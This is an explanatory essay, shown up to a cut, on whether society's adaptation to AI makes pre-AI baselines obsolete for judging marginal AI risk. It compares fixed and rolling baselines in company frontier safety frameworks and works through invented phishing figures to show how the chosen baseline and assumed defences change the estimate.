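# Does Society's Adaptation to AI Make Pre-AI Baselines Obsolete for Judging AI Risk?

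## What does it mean to judge an AI model's risk against a baseline?

In AI risk assessment, a baseline is the state of the world against which an assessor compares a new AI model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models, use baselines when deciding whether to release a model and how much protection it needs. They want to know how much the model raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. The answer depends on the baseline, which might be a world with no AI, a world with the AI of some past year, or the world on the day of release.

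People disagree about the right baseline because society changes between model releases. Some argue that a baseline from before modern AI is out of date. They say that software companies patch their products, DNA suppliers screen their orders, legislators pass laws and ordinary people grow warier, so a comparison with the world before modern AI overstates the risk the next model adds. Others reply that these changes arrive later than the capabilities that prompted them, and that whoever sets a moving baseline can manipulate it.

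### Total risk and marginal risk

Total risk is the whole expected harm at a given time, whatever its cause. To compute it, one would multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. Some authors call it absolute risk. Marginal risk is a difference:

*marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline*

Suppose a town has 100 burglaries a year. A shop then starts selling an electronic pick that opens the most common kind of door lock, and burglaries rise to 130 a year. If the baseline is the town before the pick went on sale, the pick's marginal risk is 30 burglaries a year. A householder thinking about insurance cares about the total of 130, while a council thinking about banning the pick needs to know the marginal risk.

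Developers lean on marginal risk partly because they face a decision similar to the council's, and partly because total risk is hard to measure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little evidence. An assessor can still meaningfully compare two risks when the absolute probability of each is uncertain.

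In practice, assessors often compare people with and without a model's help, rather than whole worlds with and without the model. They look for uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. Uplift is only part of marginal risk. To estimate marginal risk, an assessor also has to estimate how many people would try the task, how many of them would get the model, and what would stop them. For example, a model may double a novice's skill at breaking into a program but add almost no risk if everyone who runs the program has already patched it.

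The patch is an example of adaptation, which is a change outside the AI model that reduces the harm done by a capability that is already available. Safeguards, by contrast, are protections that a developer puts on its own model, such as refusals, filters and limits on access. The shop would be using a safeguard if it sold its pick only to licensed locksmiths, whereas householders would be adapting if they changed their locks.

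### Fixed and rolling baselines

Williams and colleagues list many possible baselines, including human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. For the dispute about adaptation, the most important distinction is between fixed and rolling baselines. A fixed baseline stays at one date, while a rolling baseline is updated with each release to include the models and defences that exist at the time.

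Michael Chen and Jide Alaga drew a closely related distinction in 2025, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Their "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. Their "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A pre-AI baseline is therefore a kind of fixed baseline. The label is a little loose, since chatbots were already widely used in 2023. In practice, "pre-AI" can mean no AI at all, internet search only, or the AI of 2023.

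Chen and Alaga define the post-AI baseline by which models people can already get. A full rolling baseline changes with both what attackers can already obtain and what defenders have built. These two changes are easy to confuse because either can make a new model's marginal risk look smaller, but they have quite different effects on total risk.

The lock-pick example illustrates both. Suppose a rival shop had been selling a similar pick for a year, and the town already had 125 burglaries when the first shop put its own pick on sale. Burglaries again rise to 130. That total is the same under either baseline, but the new pick adds only 5 burglaries compared with the day before it went on sale, while the two picks together add 30 compared with the time before either was sold.

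Suppose instead that there is no rival shop, but half the households have fitted a lock that the pick cannot open. If the extra burglaries fall in proportion, the pick adds 15 where it would have added 30, and the town has 115 burglaries in all. The marginal figure is smaller here because people are safer, whereas with the rival shop it was smaller because the damage had already happened. An assessor who reports only that "the marginal risk is small" does not say which reason applies. The argument that society's adaptation makes old baselines obsolete is mainly about cases like the locks, but much of the writing on baselines is about cases like the rival shop.

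Rolling baselines are also used outside AI. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This standard gets stricter as the state of the art improves. A comparison with competitors can instead loosen the standard when a competitor is careless. The brief's example is an aviation company that asks a regulator for permission to lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths, a request the regulator would be very unlikely to grant.

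### The Frontier Model Forum's two approaches

Developers mostly set out their baselines in frontier AI frameworks, documents describing how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed its members' frameworks in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Its members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

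The survey distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold is met when the safeguards are good enough for the developer to release the model anyway. Baselines matter for both, but the Forum sees the release decision as the main difficulty. It says developers base that decision on the model's capabilities, the expected effectiveness of the safeguards, and "societal resilience". Adaptation produces something close to societal resilience, so industry practice already takes account of defences outside the model, at least on paper.

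The Forum describes two approaches to setting the baseline. Under the first, static historical standards, a developer sets its risk thresholds at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjusts them. This gives consistency and a clear benchmark. But the Forum argues that a static standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to sustain it without common standards across the industry or between countries. The Forum adds that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

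In what the Forum calls marginal risk assessments, a developer considers the risk that its model adds beyond what is already possible. This approach can respond to a changing world. Its main drawback is "risk creep", in which many small increases, each below the threshold, add up to a large one. A careless developer could also shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a dangerous model.

The Forum's labels can mislead because it uses "marginal" only for comparisons with the present. A comparison with the world of 2023 also yields a marginal risk under the formula above, and Williams and colleagues count it as one. Two people can therefore agree that a company "uses marginal risk" and have opposite policies in mind.

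Of the objections to static standards, only the one about evolving threats bears on whether adaptation makes the old baseline obsolete, because it implies that a standard from 2023 may no longer measure the right thing. The competitive handicap and the lack of common standards make a fixed baseline harder to keep, but neither is a reason to think it measures risk incorrectly.

The Frontier Model Forum called the choice between the approaches an open question. It suggested a compromise in which developers would commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry-wide baseline and share enough about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to make the comparison.

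### The baselines in company frameworks

The table below lists the comparisons that six companies use. The Anthropic row follows the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the other rows follow the wording that Williams and colleagues quoted in October 2025. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so each row is accurate only as of its source's date.

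| Company and version | What the company compares its model with | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023; for decisions to go ahead, possibly the risks from other developers' models | Fixed for the threshold, rolling for the decision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor's highly capable model that lacks comparable safeguards | Rolling, where the competitor clause applies |
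| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other publicly available models with weaker security | Rolling, for security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | The same threat scenario without "this particular model" | Rolling |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Currently available tools and information, including open-weights models | Rolling |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Other public research or existing tools, "such as internet search" | Unclear |

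Anthropic is the only one of the six with a date in its baseline. The date applies to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work, from design through to dissemination, that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Such a team might be a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top institutions. A footnote explains "otherwise" as meaning, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If last year's models could already help such a team do this work but the models of 2023 could not, a new model that only matched last year's would still cross the threshold.

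The same policy's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons has no such footnote. It covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but Anthropic does not specify what that help is compared with.

Anthropic uses the historical record to judge whether a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. One way to meet the threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly stems from automation. Anthropic measures the doubling against the pace it would expect and against the fastest sustained pace it has observed without significant help from AI. Under the July 2026 revision, the threshold is not crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without advanced AI tools. This case matters beyond this threshold because it separates two baselines that both sound like "no AI": the world before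 AI made a difference, and the present world with AI taken out. The second baseline would keep every patch and law introduced since AI began to make a difference.

Besides using a dated baseline, Anthropic has changed its general approach to judging risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In the introduction to version 3.4, Anthropic explains that it used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, and that it now considers risk across the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

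Risk across the industry is a form of total risk, but considering it also allows for marginal arguments. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies on this argument, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

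Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe an "escape clause" in the policy before version 3.0 that would have let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. On their reading, Anthropic has started from a lower level for future protections since the February 2026 rewrite, and will raise them if other companies raise theirs or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started from a high level and could come down. It has not weakened the protections already in place.

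OpenAI's April 2025 clause works much like Anthropic's old one and uses the language of baselines. If another developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability (the framework's two capability thresholds) without comparable safeguards, this could raise "the baseline risk of severe harm" in the world and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI could then lower its requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this had happened and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim to be doing so.

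Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, had no such provision. The company added one in February 2025, stating that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but removed that sentence in September 2025. The remaining language is narrower. For instance, the company may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security, because securing one model achieves little when a similarly capable one is already publicly available.

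Of the six versions, Meta's makes it hardest to show that a model is dangerous. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without that model. Under a literal reading, if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would reach the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other one. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the rule.

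Regulators have not settled the question either. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to secure it. They find it less clear whether the company may use the same comparison for its safety measures, such as filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests.

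In nearly all of this wording, the baseline moves because other AI models have appeared or because competitors protect theirs less, both of which concern what attackers can use. Microsoft comes closest to accounting for defenders. Its assessment includes the uplift over available tools and also "societal and institutional factors" that affect whether and how a hazard materialises. A company could use that phrase to give credit for better patching or screening, or equally to lower an estimate without naming any particular defence.

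Even the simplest baseline, a world without AI, is ambiguous. In 2024 Koessler and co-authors noted that a comparison with the world "without AI" may or may not include the models already on the market. Amazon's wording is ambiguous in the same way. Amazon measures uplift beyond "existing tools", such as internet search, but a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser is arguably an existing tool too. Chen and Alaga found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use, and recommended that they do. In the town with two shops, the answer is 5 burglaries if "without the pick" means without this shop's pick, and 30 if it means without any pick.

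## Why would adaptation make a pre-AI baseline obsolete?

The case against pre-AI baselines begins with the observation that a dangerous capability does more or less damage depending on how well people have protected themselves. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The harm that a model causes depends on society's defences as well as on the model's capabilities.
2. Defences improve in response to each release.
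3. A comparison with the world before modern AI leaves those improvements out.
4. Therefore, such a comparison overstates the risk that a new model adds.

The weak version of this argument is that old estimates of risk need updating. Suppose someone estimated in 2023 how many companies a criminal could break into with an AI phishing tool. If companies have since changed how their staff log in, an assessor in 2026 should redo the estimate. The strong version is that assessors should replace the pre-AI baseline with a rolling one.

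The weak version follows fairly directly from the premises. The strong version also requires the premise that an assessor can't bring the defences up to date while still asking what a model adds to a world without AI. Most of the writers discussed below defend one or two of the premises. They support the weak version at most, and several had quite different aims.

### Why harm depends on defences

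*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a model to the damage it causes into five stages. A developer creates a capability (development), it becomes available to various users (diffusion), and someone uses it in a way that could cause harm (use). This leads to a first harmful event (initial harm), and further damage follows (impact). In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's files. The impact might come later, if the criminal sells the files to a state that copies a weapon.

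Safeguards and release decisions affect development and diffusion. Adaptation affects the later stages, and Bernardi and colleagues name one kind for each:

- **Avoidance** makes harmful use harder or more costly. A company can hide its staff's contact details from strangers, and a government can deter offenders with a credible threat of punishment.
- **Defence** makes a harmful use less likely to succeed. A company can train its staff to spot phishing, or require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
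- **Remedy** limits the damage after a harmful use has succeeded. The manufacturer could keep some false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what it has bought.

"Defence" is narrower in this scheme than in most of the debate, where people use the word for all three.

Each kind of adaptation acts on the harm that remains after the previous one, so their effects multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 phishing attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim £10,000. The yearly loss is £500,000. Now suppose avoidance cuts the attempts to 800, defence cuts the success rate to 3%, and remedy cuts the cost of each success to £7,500. The loss falls by 64%, to £180,000, although no single measure cuts its figure by more than 40%.

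If a new model then doubles the number of attempts, it adds £180,000 a year. An assessor using the old figures would have predicted £500,000, nearly three times as much. That prediction is a frozen-defence estimate, meaning one that sets a new model against the defences of an earlier date. But the £180,000 figure is right only if the new model leaves the defences intact. If the model also wrote emails good enough to fool trained staff, and the success rate went back up to 5%, it would add £420,000.

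Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave assessors a procedure for taking defences into account. They were writing about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download and modify them. Their framework asks an assessor to:

1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
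2. describe the existing risk without open models;
3. describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given that starting point;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the new risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Existing defences may be enough to deal with a new threat. For instance, a filter that detects phishing emails can work whether a person or a model wrote them. Existing defences may also be inadequate, as when AI-generated child sexual abuse material overwhelms the police. People can also build new defences, so Kapoor and colleagues argue that an estimate of marginal risk should anticipate how defences will evolve in reaction to the risk. This goes further than updating an old estimate because it counts defences that nobody has built yet, which makes the estimate only as reliable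 as the forecast of those defences.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the framework on two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for one of them, using models to find security flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use both those tools and the new models, and in February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way. They assumed, however, that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

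The other was making sexual images of real people without their consent. People had long done this with Photoshop, but open models made it much easier for non-experts to produce images of a specific person. Many of these models can run on a phone, and nobody can recall the copies people already have. Websites can take images down, but users can move to anonymous or encrypted channels. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the plausible defences hard to put in place. Where defences have barely improved, a pre-AI comparison misses little adaptation, so researchers have to assess separately for each kind of misuse whether it overstates the risk.

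Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

### Whether defences improve with each release

Much of the evidence that societies adapt to dangerous technologies comes from history. Bernardi and colleagues point to pedestrian collisions and smoking in the United Kingdom, both of which rose and later fell. In an article, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi adds that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. He credits seat belts, crumple zones, airbags, speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving.

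A 1960s estimate of how many deaths each extra car would cause would eventually have been badly wrong if nobody had revised it. The road example therefore supports the weak version of the argument. It gives less support to the strong version, because a world without cars is still the right comparison for working out how many people cars kill. The example also mixes adaptation with protections built into the product. Manufacturers build crumple zones into cars, which makes them more like a developer's safeguards than like adaptation.

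Bernardi and colleagues say that some adaptation arises spontaneously but that it usually benefits from planning and effort. They point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. A resilient society repeatedly assesses the risks, identifies possible responses, carries out the best ones and measures whether they work.

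Software security offers a closer precedent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the 2024 framework, discusses "fuzzers", programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to expose its flaws. Programmers have used them for years. Fuzzers find flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them as core tools and could use them to greater advantage because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether language models call for extraordinary measures if society has already absorbed a change of this size.

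The 2026 essay defends a position that Narayanan and Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because products, organisations and laws change more slowly than AI methods. Factory owners saw little productivity gain from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their factories around it. To show a similar lag with AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

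In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor made clear that their case about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability and on whether society invests in resilience, not on slow diffusion. They point out that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Defenders often have to go through it. A hospital that wants to scan its systems with a new model, for example, has to find the money, get approval and train its staff. So although slow diffusion gives people time to prepare, it may slow the defence more than the attack.

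They also concede that earlier transitions weren't smooth. When malicious software first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset the balance again, and they say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming.

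These concessions matter because the argument against pre-AI baselines depends on defences having already improved. Bernardi and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, mostly recommend improvements that they think governments and companies have not yet made. A programme for hardening hospitals is evidence that people could make hospitals safer, but it lowers this year's estimate of risk only if hospitals have carried it out.

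### What a pre-AI comparison leaves out

Even a defence that works well may not make an old baseline out of date. In *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training.

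But as they say themselves, people developed these defences over decades against human attackers, so a baseline set in 2023 already includes them. The same is true of fuzzers. Such defences are a good reason to think that a new model adds less risk than we would expect from its capabilities, but a pre-AI comparison can take them fully into account. Only defences built or strengthened since the baseline date can make the baseline obsolete.

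Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the argument's conclusion when they recommend measuring the balance between offence and defence in each field, instead of offensive capabilities alone. An assessor who followed this advice would have to keep track of current defences. But they don't ask anyone to stop comparing AI with the world before it. They make such a comparison themselves when they write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, given how much information about bioweapons is already online.

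Other people who doubt that AI adds much danger also favour early baselines. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should create new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks "relative to existing computer systems". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote him as part of a diverse group that wants strong evidence before governments commit themselves, but they object that too high a standard of evidence can delay the transparency rules that would produce that evidence. They also note that forecasts of marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative. Casado's comparison matters to the dispute about baselines because someone who expects AI to add little to the risks of ordinary computers has no need to argue that a pre-AI baseline is obsolete.

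Among developers, the Frontier Model Forum comes closest to this argument when it remarks that static standards ignore how threats evolve. Other statements that sound similar concern rival models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk of an open model as minimal if the model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows comparisons with competitors to help justify a deployment. Both are closer to the argument that rivals already supply the same capability than to the argument that society's defenses have improved.

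Older fields of risk management can account for defences without discarding the original baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they distinguish inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. A safety engineer can update the residual figure whenever a new protection is added and keep the inherent figure for reference. This practice fits the weak version of the argument but does not support the strong one.

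### The cost of overstating risk

The argument is strongest on the harm that overstating a risk can do. A developer or government that acts on an inflated estimate may withhold a useful model. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of restricting what a model can say about virology, which might hinder a bioterrorist but might also hinder students and scientists who are trying to combat disease. They argue that a society that has adapted can enjoy more of a model's benefits without taking unacceptable risks.

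Withholding a model can also deprive defenders of a tool. Google, for example, finds potential security problems in open-source programs more effectively because it has added language models to its testing software. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers make their models useless at finding flaws, defenders will lose this help, while motivated attackers can train models of their own. Some of their critics share this worry. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be right, because it is especially dangerous to slow down defence while adversaries speed up their attacks.

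Together, these points make the best case for keeping defences current. Suppose defenders use each new model to find and repair flaws in their software. The next model then has fewer flaws to exploit, so a pre-AI comparison that ignores the repairs overstates the danger. If the developer withholds that model because of the overestimate, defenders repair less. When another developer releases an equally capable model some months later, attackers find flaws that defenders would otherwise have fixed, so the overestimate has helped cause the predicted harm. This scenario is hypothetical and depends on defenders making the repairs, but the delay is realistic. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

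They also cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals hide their communications. The government imposed export controls, proposed mandatory "backdoors" through which it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have weakened a technology that now protects people from crime.

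Still, a developer can release a model to some people and not others. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company widens access gradually, partly to give people time to adapt. A company can also let defenders use a model before the public can. Funding can help defenders too, though Narayanan and Kapoor consider OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme important but insufficient on its own. The harm done by an overestimate therefore depends on how the developer responds to it, and is smaller if hospitals and software companies get the model anyway.

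Underestimating risk also causes harm, and some of it is permanent. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, a developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back. An assessor who gives credit for a defence that most people have not installed could help justify an irreversible release. The harm from overstating risk is therefore a reason to measure current defences accurately, which will sometimes raise the risk estimate. Bernardi and colleagues worried that readers would take their work as a call to put less emphasis on controlling the models themselves. They wrote that successful adaptation should not give developers free rein to make risky deployment decisions.

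## Does adaptation call for a new reference point, or only for up-to-date defences?

An assessor who compares a new model with a baseline has to choose a reference point, which is the date or level of AI to compare with, and a set of defences to assume when estimating how much harm the new model would do. The weak version of the argument about adaptation concerns only the defences. In the strong version, the reference point has to move as well, and that further step needs checking.

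Risk can be written as a function of two variables, *R(capability, defences)*. R is the expected harm per year, capability is the AI that attackers can use, and defences are the protections in place outside the model. The variables can change separately, so an assessor who has picked a pre-AI or post-AI baseline still has to decide which defences to assume.

### A phishing example

Suppose criminals send phishing emails to the companies in a city, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The yearly harm is:

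*harm = attempts × success rate × $50,000*

A new AI model lets the criminals write more emails and make them more convincing. The companies respond by giving their staff security keys, small devices that make a stolen password useless on its own. Later, someone releases a more capable model. The table gives invented figures for five situations.

| Situation | AI available to criminals | Defences | Attempts a year | Success rate | Yearly harm |
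|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | Old | 1,000 | 2% | $1.0m |
| b | New model | Old | 3,000 | 4% | $6.0m |
| c | New model | New | 3,000 | 1% | $1.5m |
| d | None | New | 1,000 | 0.5% | $0.25m |
| e | Next model | New | 4,000 | 1.5% | $3.0m |

The city has lived through (a) and is now in (c), so in principle someone could work out the yearly rate of harm in both from police and insurance records. Situation (b) is the period after the new model comes out and before the keys arrive. Nobody will ever observe (d), in which the companies have keys but the criminals have no AI, and (e) is a forecast.

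An assessor could subtract these figures in several ways, and might describe almost any of the results as "the marginal risk".

| Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| b − a | $5.0m | The new model's effect if nobody improved their defences (a frozen-defence estimate) |
| c − a | $0.5m | The rise in harm since before AI, with current defences |
| c − d | $1.25m | The harm that AI adds, given today's defences |
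| e − c | $1.5m | What the next model adds to today's harm (a rolling baseline) |
| e − a | $2.0m | The rise in harm since before AI, once the next model is out |

Because society has adapted, the $5.0m figure overstates the present danger. It is ten times the rise in harm since before AI, and four times the harm that AI adds under today's defences. But c − a, c − d and e − a all use current defences and still compare with a world without AI. The assessor can therefore correct the mistake by updating the defences, without changing the reference point.

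The rolling figure is still useful because it shows the next model's developer how much harm withholding the model would prevent, provided that criminals couldn't get an equivalent elsewhere. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sees value in comparing a new language model with other language models for this purpose. It also warns that overall risk could grow exponentially if developers always use existing models as the baseline, and it rules out basing releases of open-weight models on comparisons with the developer's previous open release.

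For the next model, the fixed-date figure exceeds the rolling figure by $0.5m. This is exactly the rise in harm since before AI, and the same relationship holds whatever the numbers are:

*(e − a) − (e − c) = c − a*

Moving the baseline forward therefore makes the next model look less dangerous only if harm has risen since the old date. Suppose the keys had worked so well that today's harm was $0.8m, below the pre-AI level. If the next model still raised harm to $3.0m, the increase would be $2.2m from the rolling baseline and $2.0m from the fixed one. So people who think society has more than made up for AI's dangers should expect a rolling baseline to show a larger increase than a fixed one.

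A rolling baseline doesn't remove the assumption of frozen defences either. The $3.0m forecast assumes that the companies keep their current defences. If they respond to the next model as they did to the last one, this forecast will be too high for the same reason the $6.0m forecast was.

### Would the companies have bought the keys anyway?

The harm AI does to the city could be either $0.5m or $1.25m a year, depending on what the companies would have done without AI. If they bought the keys only because of AI-written emails, a city without AI would still be losing $1.0m a year, and AI has added $0.5m. If they would have bought the keys anyway, because ordinary phishing was already costing them money, a city without AI would be losing only $0.25m, and AI has added $1.25m. The figure could also fall in between. For example, if they would have chosen a cheaper measure that cut the success rate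 to 1%, a city without AI would be losing $0.5m, and AI has added $1.0m.

So a comparison with the past can understate AI's effect as well as overstate it. Security was already improving before language models existed, and c − a subtracts all later improvement from the harm AI causes, including improvement unrelated to AI.

The credit also depends on the order in which an assessor counts the two changes. If the model comes first, it adds $5.0m and the keys then remove $4.5m. If the keys come first, they remove $0.75m and the model then adds $1.25m. The total change is $0.5m either way. Ratios avoid this problem here, because the model multiplies the harm by six with or without the keys, and the keys divide it by four with or without the model. An assessor's estimate of "six times" would therefore still be correct after the keys were adopted, while an estimate of "$5.0m" would not. But the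 ratios stay constant only if a defence stops the same share of AI-assisted attacks as of ordinary ones. A filter that caught only AI-written emails would lower the multiplier, and training staff to spot only clumsy emails would raise it.

Defenders may use AI too. If the companies' best defence were an AI filter, "no AI, new defences" would be impossible, and the assessor would have to specify that only the criminals lack AI. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) similarly treats the two sides separately. It examines how AI amplifies each of seven steps in an attack, then how AI changes defences, before predicting which side will benefit more.

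Finding out what would have happened without AI is getting harder. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. They also expect data on attacks made without AI to become scarcer as attackers build AI into their work in ways outsiders can't see. Estimates of uplift would then have no reliable baseline, and researchers might have to recruit participants and compare those with AI to those without it.

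In the phishing example, (d) therefore becomes harder to estimate every year, while (a) is already in the records, which is a practical advantage of a fixed date. Studies with recruited participants could help estimate (d), as long as both groups face today's defences. Testing everyone on systems from 2023 would measure the success rates in (a) and (b) instead.

### Who pays for the defences?

Suppose the keys, which we have so far treated as free, cost the companies $1.0m a year. The companies now lose $1.5m a year to phishing and spend $1.0m on keys, a total of $2.5m, compared with $1.0m before AI. This leaves them $1.5m a year worse off, whereas with free keys they would be $0.5m worse off.

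The keys are still worth buying, because without them the companies would lose $6.0m a year. If there were no AI, though, the keys would have reduced losses by only $0.75m, less than their price, so a company that weighed the costs would not have bought them. That is a reason to attribute their full cost to AI. If the keys cost only $0.5m, they would have paid for themselves even without AI, and companies might have bought them anyway. In that case, their cost would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, leaving AI's contribution at $1.25m. Real companies often fail to buy protection that would save them money, so price is only a rough guide to what they would have done without AI.

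A rolling comparison also leaves out the cost of the keys. The companies pay for them both before and after the next model's release, so e − c stays at $1.5m, while e − a rises from $2.0m to $3.0m. Once the baseline has moved, no later assessment will include what people spend each year adapting to earlier models.

It also matters who pays for the defences. A developer that reports a rise of $0.5m is taking credit for keys that other people bought. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats the cost of mitigation as one of three trade-offs in deciding how much risk to accept, along with the balance of harms and benefits and the handling of uncertainty. It calls regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. A regulator at least has to answer to the people who bear these costs, which a developer has an obvious reason to overlook.

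### The risk models of December 2025

In December 2025, researchers led by the organisation SaferAI published one of the first attempts to estimate such quantities for real attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explained the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They calculated the yearly damage from each kind by multiplying four factors:

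*damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

This is the phishing formula with the number of attempts split in two. It has no factor for spending on defences, so the result would not include the cost of the keys.

To set the no-AI baseline, the researchers used historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and asked an expert to review each model. In one check, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they gave a reviewer, and he objected to all three. Most of their statistics covered the previous two or three years. Murray and colleagues argue that attackers had not yet widely adopted AI in that period, and that the AI of the time was of little use for hacking anyway. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5%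 of the tasks in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

Their baseline is therefore a world in which chatbots existed but AI barely helped attackers. This reasoning is least convincing for phishing. A model that fails at hacking exercises may still write a persuasive email, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no benchmark for social engineering (tricking people). If criminals were already using chatbots to write phishing emails in those years, the baseline includes some harm from AI, so the estimated increase for phishing is too small.

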